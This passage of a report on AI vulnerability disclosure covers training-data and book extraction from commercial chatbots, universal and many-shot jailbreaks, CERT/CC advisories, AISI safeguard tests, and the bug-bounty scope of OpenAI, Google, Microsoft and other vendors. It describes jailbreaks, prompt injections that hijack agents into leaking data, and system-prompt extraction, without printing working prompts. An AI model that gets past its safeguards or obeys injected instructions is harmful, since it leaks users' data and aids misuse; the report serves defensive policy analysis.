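OpenAI and Google chose a fairly mild restriction, since developers could still use either feature alone. Developers who needed both at once lost that option, mainly to protect the two companies' trade secrets. A patch to curl, by contrast, protects the people who install it. The researchers saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer.

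Nobody seems to have extended the attack to the rest of a model. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) argues that this is because of how little the model's outputs reveal, not because researchers have overlooked a method. If so, a vendor can tell how much this attack exposes, which OpenAI could not easily do for memorised text. Keeping the method secret for longer would probably have achieved little, because Finlayson and colleagues also discovered the flaw at about the same time.

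### Extraction from later models

Newer models have continued to leak training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando et al., 2025) describes two attacks that undo a model's alignment. The attacks recovered thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and other commercial models.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract whole books from four commercial models. They ran the tests in August and September 2025, using a jailbreak when a model refused. The table gives the share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* that each model reproduced almost word for word in its most successful run.

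| Model | Share of the book | Jailbreak needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | no |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | no |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | yes |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so these figures are not a ranking of the models by overall risk. *Harry Potter* was also an unusually successful example. Most attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. But the researchers needed no jailbreak for two of the models, so those models had hardly any safeguard to repair.

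On 9 September 2025, the team told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI that it would publish after 90 days. The paper records acknowledgements from all but xAI. When the period ended on 9 December, the method still worked on some of the systems. Anthropic had by then removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat application, though companies regularly retire old models anyway. There was still no general fix when the paper appeared in January 2026.

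Authors whose books a model has memorised have an interest in public disclosure that a vendor may not share. The judges in two American copyright cases noted that the plaintiffs had not shown the models could reproduce substantial parts of their work. A German court held that both the output and the memorised text inside a model can be infringing copies, though the ruling was under appeal when the paper came out. On that view, a filter that stops the output would leave the copy inside the model and make that copy harder for the author to prove.

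Academic researchers now commonly follow the software industry's timetable for disclosing such findings. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) advises them to contact the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication. For open-weight models, it recommends only a best effort to alert the developers or hosting platforms.

A 2026 case suggests that vendors still respond better when a flaw lies in the interface and the damage is easy to see. In May, a researcher named Green disclosed a weakness in how vendors handled the hidden reasoning that some models produce before they answer, but said the vendors did not acknowledge any security implications. Another team later used the weakness to read hidden reasoning in public datasets and found 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, including passwords. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports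 that every model provider the team contacted acknowledged its report, and that the same attacks then stopped working.

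## Universal jailbreaks: flaws shared by many vendors and without a complete fix

In July 2023, while Milad Nasr was still puzzling over ChatGPT's strange output, he, Nicholas Carlini and four other researchers published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The paper described a way to produce jailbreaks that worked for a wide range of forbidden requests and on chatbots from competing companies. OpenAI could block one known way of extracting training data by changing its own filter, but a jailbreak that works on many vendors' models needs a separate defence at each of them. The researchers also thought it unclear whether anyone could adequately fix the underlying weakness.

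### Three disclosures

In April 2024 Anthropic published *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), about a jailbreak its own staff had found. The jailbreak worked on Claude and on other companies' models, so Anthropic was the finder, an affected vendor and a competitor of the other affected vendors. A year later CERT/CC published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), about jailbreaks that outsiders had reported to it.

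| | Zou and colleagues, July 2023 | Anthropic, April 2024 | CERT/CC, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who heard first | OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic | Other AI developers and academic researchers | DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI, Meta and X |
| Notice before publication | Not stated | Not stated | 50 days for the first five, 38 for Meta, 17 for X |
| What became public | The method and the code | The method and the test results | The affected products and a short outline of each jailbreak |
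| What stayed secret | The full prompts and the most dangerous output | Nothing technical | The prompts themselves |
| What vendors did | Not stated | Anthropic added defences to its own products | Some changed their services, according to CERT/CC |

Zou and colleagues and Anthropic gave much the same reasons for publishing their methods. They said that the attacks were simple, that earlier research contained similar ones, and that other people would probably find them soon. Anthropic also hoped outside researchers would help it find a defence, and wanted AI companies to get used to sharing such findings with each other.

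Both also judged that publication would do little extra harm at the time. Zou and colleagues pointed out that handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating widely. Anthropic thought the models of early 2024 did not yet pose "truly catastrophic risks", so it was better to expose the weakness before more dangerous models arrived.

That judgement needs rechecking with each generation of models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, compares models with human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a model first beat the experts in mid-2024, a few months after Anthropic's post, and by late 2025 every frontier model it tested could do so. A good score on these tests doesn't prove that a jailbroken model could help cause a disaster, but a researcher wanting to publish a similar method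 now would need better evidence than Anthropic's 2024 statement.

CERT/CC's case looks most like ordinary vulnerability disclosure, with a neutral coordinator, named finders and a dated record of who was told what. One of the two jailbreaks affected eight products, and the other affected seven of them. CERT/CC told five companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published on 25 April. The first five companies had slightly more than CERT/CC's usual 45 days before publication, while X had less than three weeks.

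The result was much less useful than an ordinary advisory, because readers could not work out from it which chatbots were still vulnerable. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had sent statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreaks. But its vendor list contains a statement only from DeepSeek, and records that the other six companies had sent none. Perhaps some of them replied informally. The list also omits Microsoft, although CERT/CC named Copilot as affected by both jailbreaks.

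CERT/CC's description includes DeepSeek among the products affected by both jailbreaks, but its vendor list marks DeepSeek "not affected" by one and "unknown" for the other. DeepSeek had replied that the finding was "a traditional jailbreak attack", not a vulnerability in the system's architecture, and that it would keep improving the model's protection. So DeepSeek agreed that its safeguards had failed but disagreed that CERT/CC should list this kind of failure.

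Disclosure is easier to coordinate when a jailbreak affects only one vendor, but it may still end without a clear remedy. Three months earlier, CERT/CC had published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025). Christopher Cullen, who wrote both notes, included OpenAI's response. The company thanked the finder and said it was constantly making its models more robust "while also maintaining the models' usefulness and task performance". Users can't install this continuing work as a patch or check whether it is finished.

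### Why there is no patch to wait for

Ordinary software has long had flaws that affect many vendors, and *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) proposed a protocol for coordinating their disclosure. But competing chatbots have no shared component that one party could repair for all of them. Zou and colleagues suggested that models trained on similar sources may learn similar weaknesses. Their attack worked much better on OpenAI's models than on Claude, possibly because they developed it on an open-weight model trained on ChatGPT's answers.

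Because the flaw has no single owner, the finder has to work out whom to tell. CERT/CC can do this for the finder, and reports may also reach it through FLARE-AI, a newer reporting system described in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*. But a coordinator can't make seven companies finish together. An embargo that lasts until all of them have a defence delays publication until the slowest is ready, while a shorter one means the finder publishes a method that still works against at least one of them.

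The vendors also have no affected version to name. CERT/CC's list of notes from early 2025 includes a flaw in "PyTorch Lightning 2.4.0 and earlier versions", a tool for training AI models. Programmers who use it can check their version to see whether they need to update. A note from three weeks later covers "Various GPT services". As with Copilot, customers of a hosted chatbot usually have no version to check, and the same model may have different protection depending on how people reach it. Zou and colleagues noticed that Claude's chat website appeared to have a filter that its developer interface lacked.

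*On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021), from CERT/CC's parent organisation, the Software Engineering Institute, examines what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. The April 2025 note has only CERT/CC's own case numbers, which identify the two reports but don't show customers which copies of a model are affected.

It is also hard to confirm that a jailbreak works, or that it has stopped working. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so researchers measure how often an attack succeeds. Suppose a vendor's defence reduces the success rate to 2% and every attempt is independent. An engineer who tries the attack ten times has an 82% chance of seeing no success and might close the report, but an attacker who tries it a hundred times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

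A model's output can mislead the finder. One of the reports to CERT/CC included what looked like DeepSeek's hidden instructions and internal settings. DeepSeek replied that the model had made them up. Outsiders cannot check this because only the vendor knows what its real instructions are.

A defence that works today may not last, because vendors regularly retrain their models and each round changes many behaviours at once. A new version could accept a jailbreak that the old one refused, so a careful vendor would have to keep old reports and retest them after every update. Vendors can't count on greater capability to make a model more robust. AISI found almost no relationship between a model's score on a difficult science test and its resistance to attack; differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. It also warned that a more capable model can be easier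 to attack if the filter monitoring it does not improve at the same rate.

Open-weight models have all these problems, and their developers can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. AISI points out that users can cheaply remove the training that makes these models refuse harmful requests, and can switch off any separate filter. In *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk, Davies said the open-weight models that AISI had tested were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

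This also makes an embargo less useful for open-weight models. Someone who can remove the safeguards altogether gains little from learning a jailbreak. An embargo is more useful for closed models, since an attack developed on an open model may work on them too, as Zou and colleagues showed. A finder who reports only to the open model's developer would therefore miss the vendors best able to respond. AISI sees some promise in removing harmful material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Developers would have to do this before release, and it isn't yet clear how well it works.

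### What a mitigation can do

Anthropic could have stopped its 2024 jailbreak entirely by restricting a feature that made its models more useful, but it chose not to, much as OpenAI and Google had kept the interface features that let researchers extract a model's last layer. It first trained the model to refuse this kind of attack, but this "merely delayed the jailbreak", because a more elaborate attack still succeeded. Methods that examined and altered a user's input before the model received it worked better. In one test, this lowered the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

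That is a large improvement for ordinary customers, who kept the feature they used. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, on a known attack, and said it was still looking for variations that might get through. Zou and colleagues were sceptical of such filters because researchers had spent years on similar defences in image recognition, and attackers had always managed to fool the detector and the model together. The strongest alternatives needed so much computing power, or made the models so much less accurate, that almost nobody used them.

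Since then, vendors have combined several defences, and AISI has measured how much harder this makes an attack. Its researchers pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak that gets accurate answers to many forbidden requests. They had found one in every system they had tested when AISI published its report in December 2025. In the comparison with the largest published change, they examined two leading systems released six months apart, both for requests about biological misuse:

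- On the earlier system, an expert needed 10 minutes and used a jailbreak that was already public.
- On the later system, experts needed more than 7 hours and had to develop a new one.

UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) described the increase from ten minutes to seven hours as a roughly 40-fold improvement. But AISI chose two systems and the best-defended type of request for that comparison. It reported much less progress elsewhere, and basic, publicly available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Davies gave an example of uneven protection in which finding a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content.

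Making jailbreaks harder to find still helps. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts, and many people would give up. An attacker who spends hours sending suspicious requests to a hosted model also gives the vendor more chances to notice and close the account. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can delay a dangerous ability from becoming cheap and easy to obtain, which gives governments and companies time to prepare.

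After curl repaired its buffer overflow, extra time did not help an attacker exploit that flaw in an updated copy. The defences that AISI tested made jailbreaks take longer to find, but the successful jailbreak produced answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. A jailbreak also has to be found only once. If 1,000 people use one that took seven hours to find, that is about 25 seconds of expert work per user. How widely a jailbreak spreads can therefore matter as much as how long it took to find, which makes publication a harder decision than it was for curl.

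### The case for secrecy

Security specialists have argued for a long time about whether secrecy protects anyone. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to explain why experts in computer security tend to distrust it while military experts rely on it. He asked how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders, which gives four situations:

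| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source | Public domain |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing | Military |

In open-source software, attackers can study the program anyway, and disclosure brings in more people to improve it. In a military setting, the enemy may learn something new from disclosure, and commanders can tell their own side privately. Swire thought that secrecy works best against a first attack and loses value when attackers can easily try again and learn from each failure. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) drew attention to this part of the argument, in which Swire uses L for how much an attacker learns from each attempt.

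For chatbots, L is high, because the attacker can tell immediately from the answer whether the attempt worked. It is less certain that attackers can keep trying. In the 2004 mailing-list exchange *Security & Obscurity*, security researcher Dave Aitel argued that an attacker can run a program as many times as necessary. Swire replied that this isn't always true when the program runs on somebody else's system. A hosted chatbot falls between their positions, because anyone with an account can try repeatedly, but the vendor can see the attempts and may close the account. Aitel is right about models with open weights, since an attacker can practise at home for as long as he likes.

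Swire's conclusion gives some support to private briefings. He found that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, when nobody can reach them without also informing attackers, and when no authority can make them act. A handful of companies control the defences of the main hosted chatbots, and Anthropic showed that a finder can contact them in confidence. None of these companies can order another to act, but each can change its own servers. Publication therefore adds less here than for a library like libcurl.

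Open-weight models fit the other half of his conclusion, because too many people run copies for a private warning to reach them all. But a public warning helps them only if it includes a defence they can use.

Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, largely because the vendor can write and distribute a patch. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2019) warned AI researchers against assuming that the same is true of publishing AI research that could be misused. They suggested asking, among other things, whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would have discovered the knowledge independently. They were not writing about jailbreaks, but both questions apply directly.

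A study of real attacks shows why the first question matters. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared software flaws that finders had disclosed in full with flaws that had received only limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more targets. A London School of Economics summary adds that the total number of attacks was about the same, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. The researchers inferred that defenders had put countermeasures in place faster. If no effective countermeasure exists, attacks may still start sooner, but there is much less reason to expect them to stop.

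### The harm model without a repair date

The simple model used earlier for Project Zero's deadlines can represent this. It counted 1 unit of damage for each day that a flaw is secret and 5 for each day that it is public and unpatched. If the finder publishes on day d and no patch ever arrives, the damage up to a later day T is:

damage = 1 × d + 5 × (T − d)

Each extra day of secrecy prevents 4 units, however long the finder has already waited. Publication on day 90 leads to 1,465 units in the first year, compared with 365 if the flaw stays secret. Because there is no repair for a deadline to speed up, the total in this model is lowest if the finder never publishes.

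Publication can still reduce the damage if it makes vendors add a mitigation they would otherwise have left out. Suppose that from day 150 the mitigation prevents 90% of the damage, whether or not the flaw is public.

| | Damage in one year | Damage in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Secret, no mitigation | 365 | 730 |
| Public from day 90, no mitigation | 1,465 | 3,290 |
| Public from day 90, mitigation from day 150 | 498 | 680 |
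| Secret, mitigation from day 150 | 172 | 208 |

With these invented numbers, publication followed by mitigation becomes better after 630 days than secrecy without mitigation. Many models will have been replaced by then, but a weakness that many models share can persist through all of those replacements. The relevant period may therefore be much longer than the life of one product.

The vendor does best by mitigating the flaw quietly, so the finder's decision depends largely on whether the vendor would act on a private report. A fixed rate of 5 units a day may also be too pessimistic. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cites earlier research that found total attacks grew roughly with the square root of the time since disclosure. If damage follows that pattern, the second year adds only about 41% as much as the first. That research covered ordinary software, though, where patches presumably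 caused some of the slowdown.

### Replies to the case for secrecy

Keeping a jailbreak secret prevents no further harm once somebody else publishes it. If that happens on day 60, a finder who stays silent has prevented 240 of the 1,825 units of harm that immediate publication would cause in a year, or about 13%. Anthropic and Zou and colleagues both expected others to discover their attacks, which was reasonable for such simple methods.

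It is less reasonable for the jailbreak that took AISI's experts more than seven hours. Better safeguards slow rediscovery, which makes it more worthwhile to keep a successful attack secret. The ten-minute case shows what attackers gain from publication, because the expert only had to find a public jailbreak and apply it.

That case also counts against the argument that publicity forces vendors to act, because a leading system was still vulnerable to a jailbreak that was already public. One example can't show how often this happens, and other vendors may have blocked the same attack as soon as they read about it. Private reports sometimes lead to changes. Davies said in the same talk that AISI had found and reported a number of attacks on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and on Anthropic's filters, and had worked with both companies to fix them.

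An ordinary finder can't expect the same attention as a government institute that tests models in partnership with their developers. CERT/CC had authority and a publication date, and still published without a statement from six of the seven companies it had contacted. A person who reports alone, without a bounty programme that covers that kind of jailbreak, has even less influence, and would lose their only means of putting pressure on the companies if they gave up the option of publishing.

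The remaining argument is that people need to know about the weaknesses of products they use so that they can decide whether to keep using them. Shevlane and Dafoe questioned how far this principle extends to AI research. It doesn't extend very far to jailbreaks, because the victim of a fraud or a weapon may never have used the chatbot, and so couldn't opt out even if its users were warned.

Other people can still use the information. A company that wants to put a chatbot on its website should know how easily a visitor could misuse it, and a government deciding whether to regulate needs to know whether safeguards work. Neither needs to know how to carry out the attacks, and AISI's report doesn't explain this. It gives the type of request, the hours of expert work required and the fact that every system failed. It also leaves out the names of the two systems in its main comparison, so a company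 choosing a chatbot learns that some are much better defended than others, but not which of the two took ten minutes to jailbreak.

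## OpenAI's bounty rules and the policies of 264 AI vendors

People can report ChatGPT jailbreaks to OpenAI, but the company does not pay for them under either of its public bounties. It offers up to $172,000 for a flaw in its ordinary software and up to $7,500 for certain kinds of AI misbehaviour. Whether a flaw qualifies depends largely on whether an engineer could take a specific action in response to a single report. Google and Microsoft have nearly the same limits on what qualifies, and most smaller AI vendors have not said what their limits would be.

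### "Discrete bugs"

OpenAI opened its first bounty in April 2023 on the platform Bugcrowd. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023) reported that rewards ranged from $200 to $20,000 and that the program excluded problems with the models themselves. According to the rules, model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and addressing them often takes substantial research.

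An early edition of OpenAI's rules excluded jailbreaks and getting the model to say bad things, explain how to do bad things, or write malicious code. It also excluded hallucinations, in which a model makes something up, such as when it pretends to be a computer and prints the results of commands it never ran. An inexperienced finder could easily mistake that output for a break-in. ChatGPT can also run real code in an isolated environment, so anyone who claimed to have escaped from it had to send specific output as proof.

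OpenAI would pay for a problem with a prompt or an answer only if it also had a directly verifiable impact on the security of a service. For example, a finder could earn a reward for a prompt that makes ChatGPT show another customer's conversations, but not for one that only makes it write a threatening letter.

The credit rules tied the definition of a bug even more closely to its repair. OpenAI promised to credit the first person to report a unique vulnerability "that leads to a code or configuration change". A jailbreak report may not lead to such a change. OpenAI may instead add it, along with many similar reports, to the material for a later round of training, and it would then be hard to tell whose report improved the model.

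Finders could send model problems through a separate feedback form. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to research on these problems but paid for it only in "very limited cases", mainly academic work. TechTarget noted at the time that several security researchers had recently found jailbreaks for ChatGPT, which was work the bounty excluded.

### The Safety Bug Bounty

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a second public programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for problems that could cause harm but don't meet its definition of a security vulnerability. Most of the new scope concerns agents, AI systems that act for a user, such as by browsing the web or sending messages. OpenAI accepts reports that an attacker's text can take over a victim's agent and make it leak private information or do something harmful. It also accepts reports of leaks of its own proprietary information, including details of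 its models' reasoning, and of ways to get around account suspensions or controls on automated use.

A takeover must work at least 50% of the time, which makes reports much easier to check. If an attack works half the time and each attempt is independent, an engineer who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. For an attack that works 10% of the time, the chance is 41%. The threshold also makes it easier to test a repair. Ten failures in a row would be convincing evidence that a repair had stopped the 50% attack, but the 10% attack would fail ten times in a row 35% of the time even without a repair.

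OpenAI's minimum success rate has little to do with how much harm an attack can cause. If 1,000 people's agents read a malicious message that works 10% of the time, about 100 of those people could lose data, but OpenAI's rule would exclude the attack.

A report must also describe a problem that a clear set of steps could address. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes the rules, under which OpenAI pays for "bug fixes" but not for suggestions about improving its products in general. Flaws outside the listed categories may qualify, case by case, if they offer a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* adds that OpenAI excludes issues that are easy to find or already widely known.

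In one hypothetical report, a hostile web page makes a shopping agent send the customer's home address to a stranger because the agent submits forms without asking. The finder can recommend a confirmation step. In another, a user persuades ChatGPT over a long conversation to help plan a fraud, and the finder can recommend only that OpenAI train the model better. OpenAI would probably treat the first as a bug and the second as a request for product improvement, even if the fraud would do more damage.

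The distinction between prompt injections and jailbreaks is less clear than it looks. OpenAI pays for prompt injections even though it has said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. It can do so because a vendor can often close the reported path by changing the software around the model, as happened with EchoLeak. OpenAI can sometimes block a particular jailbreak too, as it did with the published attack that extracted ChatGPT's training data, but the general weakness remains in both cases. The better reason to treat the two differently is that closing one path into an agent may protect its users for a while, whereas someone who wants forbidden answers can just try another wording.

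OpenAI's announcement is also slightly unclear about jailbreaks. It excludes them from the programme, but its examples are jailbreaks that only produce rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine, so a finder might conclude that a more dangerous jailbreak is eligible. The blunt exclusion and the demand for discrete remediation steps make that unlikely, but the case-by-case clause leaves it possible.

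### The November 2026 increase

OpenAI's safety programme pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI had raised the maximum reward in its security programme from $20,000 to $100,000, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. It raised its security rewards again on 2 November 2026, which widened the gap between the two programmes.

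Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws had more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex or the developer platform now earns up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one still earns up to $100,000. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* explains the bonuses, which multiply the base award by 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and by 1.15 for a high-quality report. A third multiplier rewards loyal finders, and the published total implies that it reaches 1.15:

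$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

That figure is an example from OpenAI, and nobody has yet received it. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports another of the company's examples, in which the award for taking over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577. The old rates seem to have been low. Parameter Labs received only $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats, according to Punto Informatico.

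The quality bonus fits OpenAI's general approach because it rewards a reliable demonstration that helps engineers isolate and fix the bug. The increase applies to security bounties, so if the safety programme's maximum is still $7,500, a skilled finder has even more reason to look for ordinary software flaws, or for an agent hijack serious enough for OpenAI to move it to the security programme.

### What OpenAI lets finders publish

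OpenAI's early bounty rules required finders to keep the details of a vulnerability confidential until the company's security team authorised their release. The team aimed to do this within 90 days of receiving the report. Finders still needed permission after the 90 days, whereas Project Zero publishes when its deadline passes. The safety bounty follows the security bounty's rules with some additions, so its finders presumably need permission too.

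OpenAI (2025) set out when it publishes CVE records in a policy dated 20 November 2025. It asks finders to stay silent while it works on a fix, and agrees on a timetable for disclosure with them once "a solution or sufficient mitigation" is in place. This wording allows for flaws that have no complete fix. But OpenAI decides when a mitigation is sufficient, and the policy sets no deadline for that decision.

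OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers to flaws in software it distributes, but not to flaws on its own servers. A hijack of an agent running on those servers would usually get no CVE record, even if OpenAI accepted the report, paid for it and blocked the attack. Microsoft did assign a CVE number to EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot. A company comparing the two assistants might wrongly conclude that ChatGPT is safer because it lacks critical CVE records like Copilot's.

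Jailbreaks, hallucinations and other "policy bypasses" fall outside the CVE policy. The early bounty rules set no timetable for replying to reports sent through the feedback form, and did not specify whether people who submitted them could publish. The rules required finders to keep "vulnerability details" confidential, which may or may not include a jailbreak. Safe harbor covered only research that followed the policy, so a finder who wanted it had a reason to be careful.

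### Google and Microsoft

Google (2023) published its first reward criteria for AI flaws in October 2023. The criteria excluded harmful uses of an AI product that were already possible with other tools, such as getting it to answer a dangerous question whose answer was already online. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* later included the same exclusion and one for copyright complaints, which had their own reporting channel.

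In October 2025 Google started a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program. Finders had already earned more than $430,000 for reporting flaws in its AI products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reported that one panel would review both security and abuse reports and pay the highest reward available in either category. The program excluded prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, in which a model does not behave as its developer intended.

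Google gives more weight to a prompt injection's effect than to its method, although its rules sound stricter than OpenAI's. Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* quotes an example that Google accepts, in which a prompt hidden in outside material makes Google Home unlock a door. Google also pays for attacks that steal sensitive data, but it excludes prompt injections that change only the model's output.

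Google tells people to report content problems through the product's own feedback function. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, quotes Google's reasons for rejecting jailbreaks, which are that a jailbreak "impacts a user's own session" and that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". The first reason works well for an embarrassing answer that only the user sees, but badly for instructions that the user then uses against somebody else. The second is close to OpenAI's argument about discrete bugs. It helps explain why Google doesn't promise a fix, but is a weaker explanation of why Google doesn't want to pay for a partial one.

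Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays $250 to $30,000 and may pay more. It excludes hallucinated code execution, attempts to reveal the model's hidden instructions, and prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker. The same exclusions apply to Microsoft 365 Copilot, where Aim found EchoLeak. These exclusions explain why Microsoft rejected at least one of John Russell's findings, the one that exposed Copilot's hidden instructions.

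Two of Microsoft's other exclusions affect flaws without a complete fix. Microsoft typically doesn't pay for types of vulnerability that it is already trying to mitigate broadly. This saves it from paying repeatedly for examples of one unsolved problem, but a finder can lose a reward because the problem is hard to fix. Microsoft also excludes flaws in OpenAI's models, which it tells finders to report to OpenAI. If such a flaw is a jailbreak, OpenAI's public programmes won't pay for it either.

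| | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text makes the product leak a victim's data | Accepted if it works at least half the time | Accepted | Accepted if the impact is severe enough |
| Jailbreak that only produces forbidden content | Excluded from public bounties | Excluded | Excluded |
| Where content problems go | A feedback form, under the early rules | Feedback function in the product | The security team's portal, marked "AI derived harm" |
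| Highest advertised award | $7,500 for safety, about $172,000 for security | $30,000 | $30,000, or more at Microsoft's discretion |

Microsoft's arrangement for content problems is the most like ordinary disclosure, because the report goes through the same portal as a security flaw.

### What 264 vendors accept

Piao and colleagues studied how common such rules are among 264 distinct vendors from nine AI-related product lists published by Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for each vendor's disclosure policy on bounty platforms, in search results, on the company's website and in the standard file where websites list a security contact. They found documents for 168 vendors. The other 96, or 36%, had no public channel for reports.

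About 40% of the 264 vendors ran a bounty and 16% ran a vulnerability disclosure program (VDP). The rest offered little more than an email address. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that develop models, 48% mentioned them, compared with 17% of the others, so a finder is more likely to get clear rules from a model's developer than from the maker of an app built on it.

The researchers divided the relevant text from those 48 vendors into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. To test the method, two of them independently coded the same 100 passages. Their agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Only one researcher coded the rest.

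The next table gives the number of times policies put some common kinds of flaw in or out of scope.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Failure of authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
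| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors were most likely to accept a flaw when they described it by its effect on security. They also nearly always accepted model extraction, which threatens their own trade secrets. This is consistent with how quickly OpenAI and Google restricted the interface that exposed part of OpenAI's models. However, only 11 of the 264 vendors took a position on jailbreaks. Most of those 11 excluded them, but the study provides little evidence of what the other 253 would do.

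In explaining their exclusions, eight vendors cited too little demonstrable impact and seven said that the model was behaving as expected. Five said that the problem could not be reproduced consistently, and four regarded the risk as low. GitHub, for example, accepted a low risk in exchange for a more usable product. Only two vendors, including OpenAI, said that a patch was impossible. The lack of a fix is central to OpenAI's rules, but vendors in general more often deny that there is a security problem. These reasons overlap in practice, since a vendor that can't fix a behaviour has an incentive to call it expected.

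Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three groups:

- **Proactive (46 vendors).** Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encouraged AI reports and explained how to make them. Another 29 added AI products or flaws to their ordinary policy. Eight, including OpenAI, sent AI problems to a separate channel that paid nothing.
- **Silent (115).** These had a policy or a contact address but said nothing about AI. Some still fixed AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, repaired a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, although its policy never mentioned such attacks.
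- **Restrictive (103).** Of these, 96 had no channel for any kind of report, and only seven explicitly refused reports about AI.

The label "restrictive" is easily misread, because most of these vendors had not rejected AI flaws in particular. A finder with an ordinary software bug would have had just as much trouble reaching them. The groups also don't exactly match the study's other figures. The 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refused AI reports total 53, but the researchers counted 48 that mentioned AI flaws.

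Policies that mentioned AI also tended to be better in other respects. About two-thirds of them offered safe harbor, compared with 18% of the others. Mentioning AI probably did not cause this difference, since larger companies with experienced security teams may write fuller policies. Of the 33 bounties that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same rates as for other flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

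### Policies and reported incidents

The study also compared these policies with reported harm. From 1,130 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, the researchers took about 320 that involved vendors in their sample, dated 2011 to 2024. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these and misinformation 15%, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about content safety.

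The apparent mismatch is hard to judge because the two percentages have different bases. The 5% is a share of all 264 vendors, most of which said nothing about AI. Policies that took a position on harmful output split almost evenly, 10 to 12. Piao and colleagues also acknowledge that the database depends on news coverage and public submissions. It is therefore likely to include a chatbot's false claim about a politician, but may miss a data leak that the vendor repairs before any journalist hears of it.

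The researchers also examined 205 policy changes between 2018 and August 2025. Vendors began to mention AI flaws only after academics had studied them and the first incidents had been reported. The earliest mention, in December 2018, was an exclusion by the travel site Tripadvisor. The researchers date Asana's rule on prompt injection to 2020, which seems doubtful because the term came into use only in 2022. If the date is wrong, Asana added the rule later than the study suggests.

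The study uses only public documents, so it can't show how vendors handle reports or what their private programmes cover. It also ended before OpenAI launched its Safety Bug Bounty and Google launched its separate AI programme. OpenAI now pays for reports of agent hijacking, so it would no longer belong entirely among the vendors that offer only an unpaid back channel, though its public treatment of jailbreaks has barely changed.

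### Whether vendors should pay for jailbreaks

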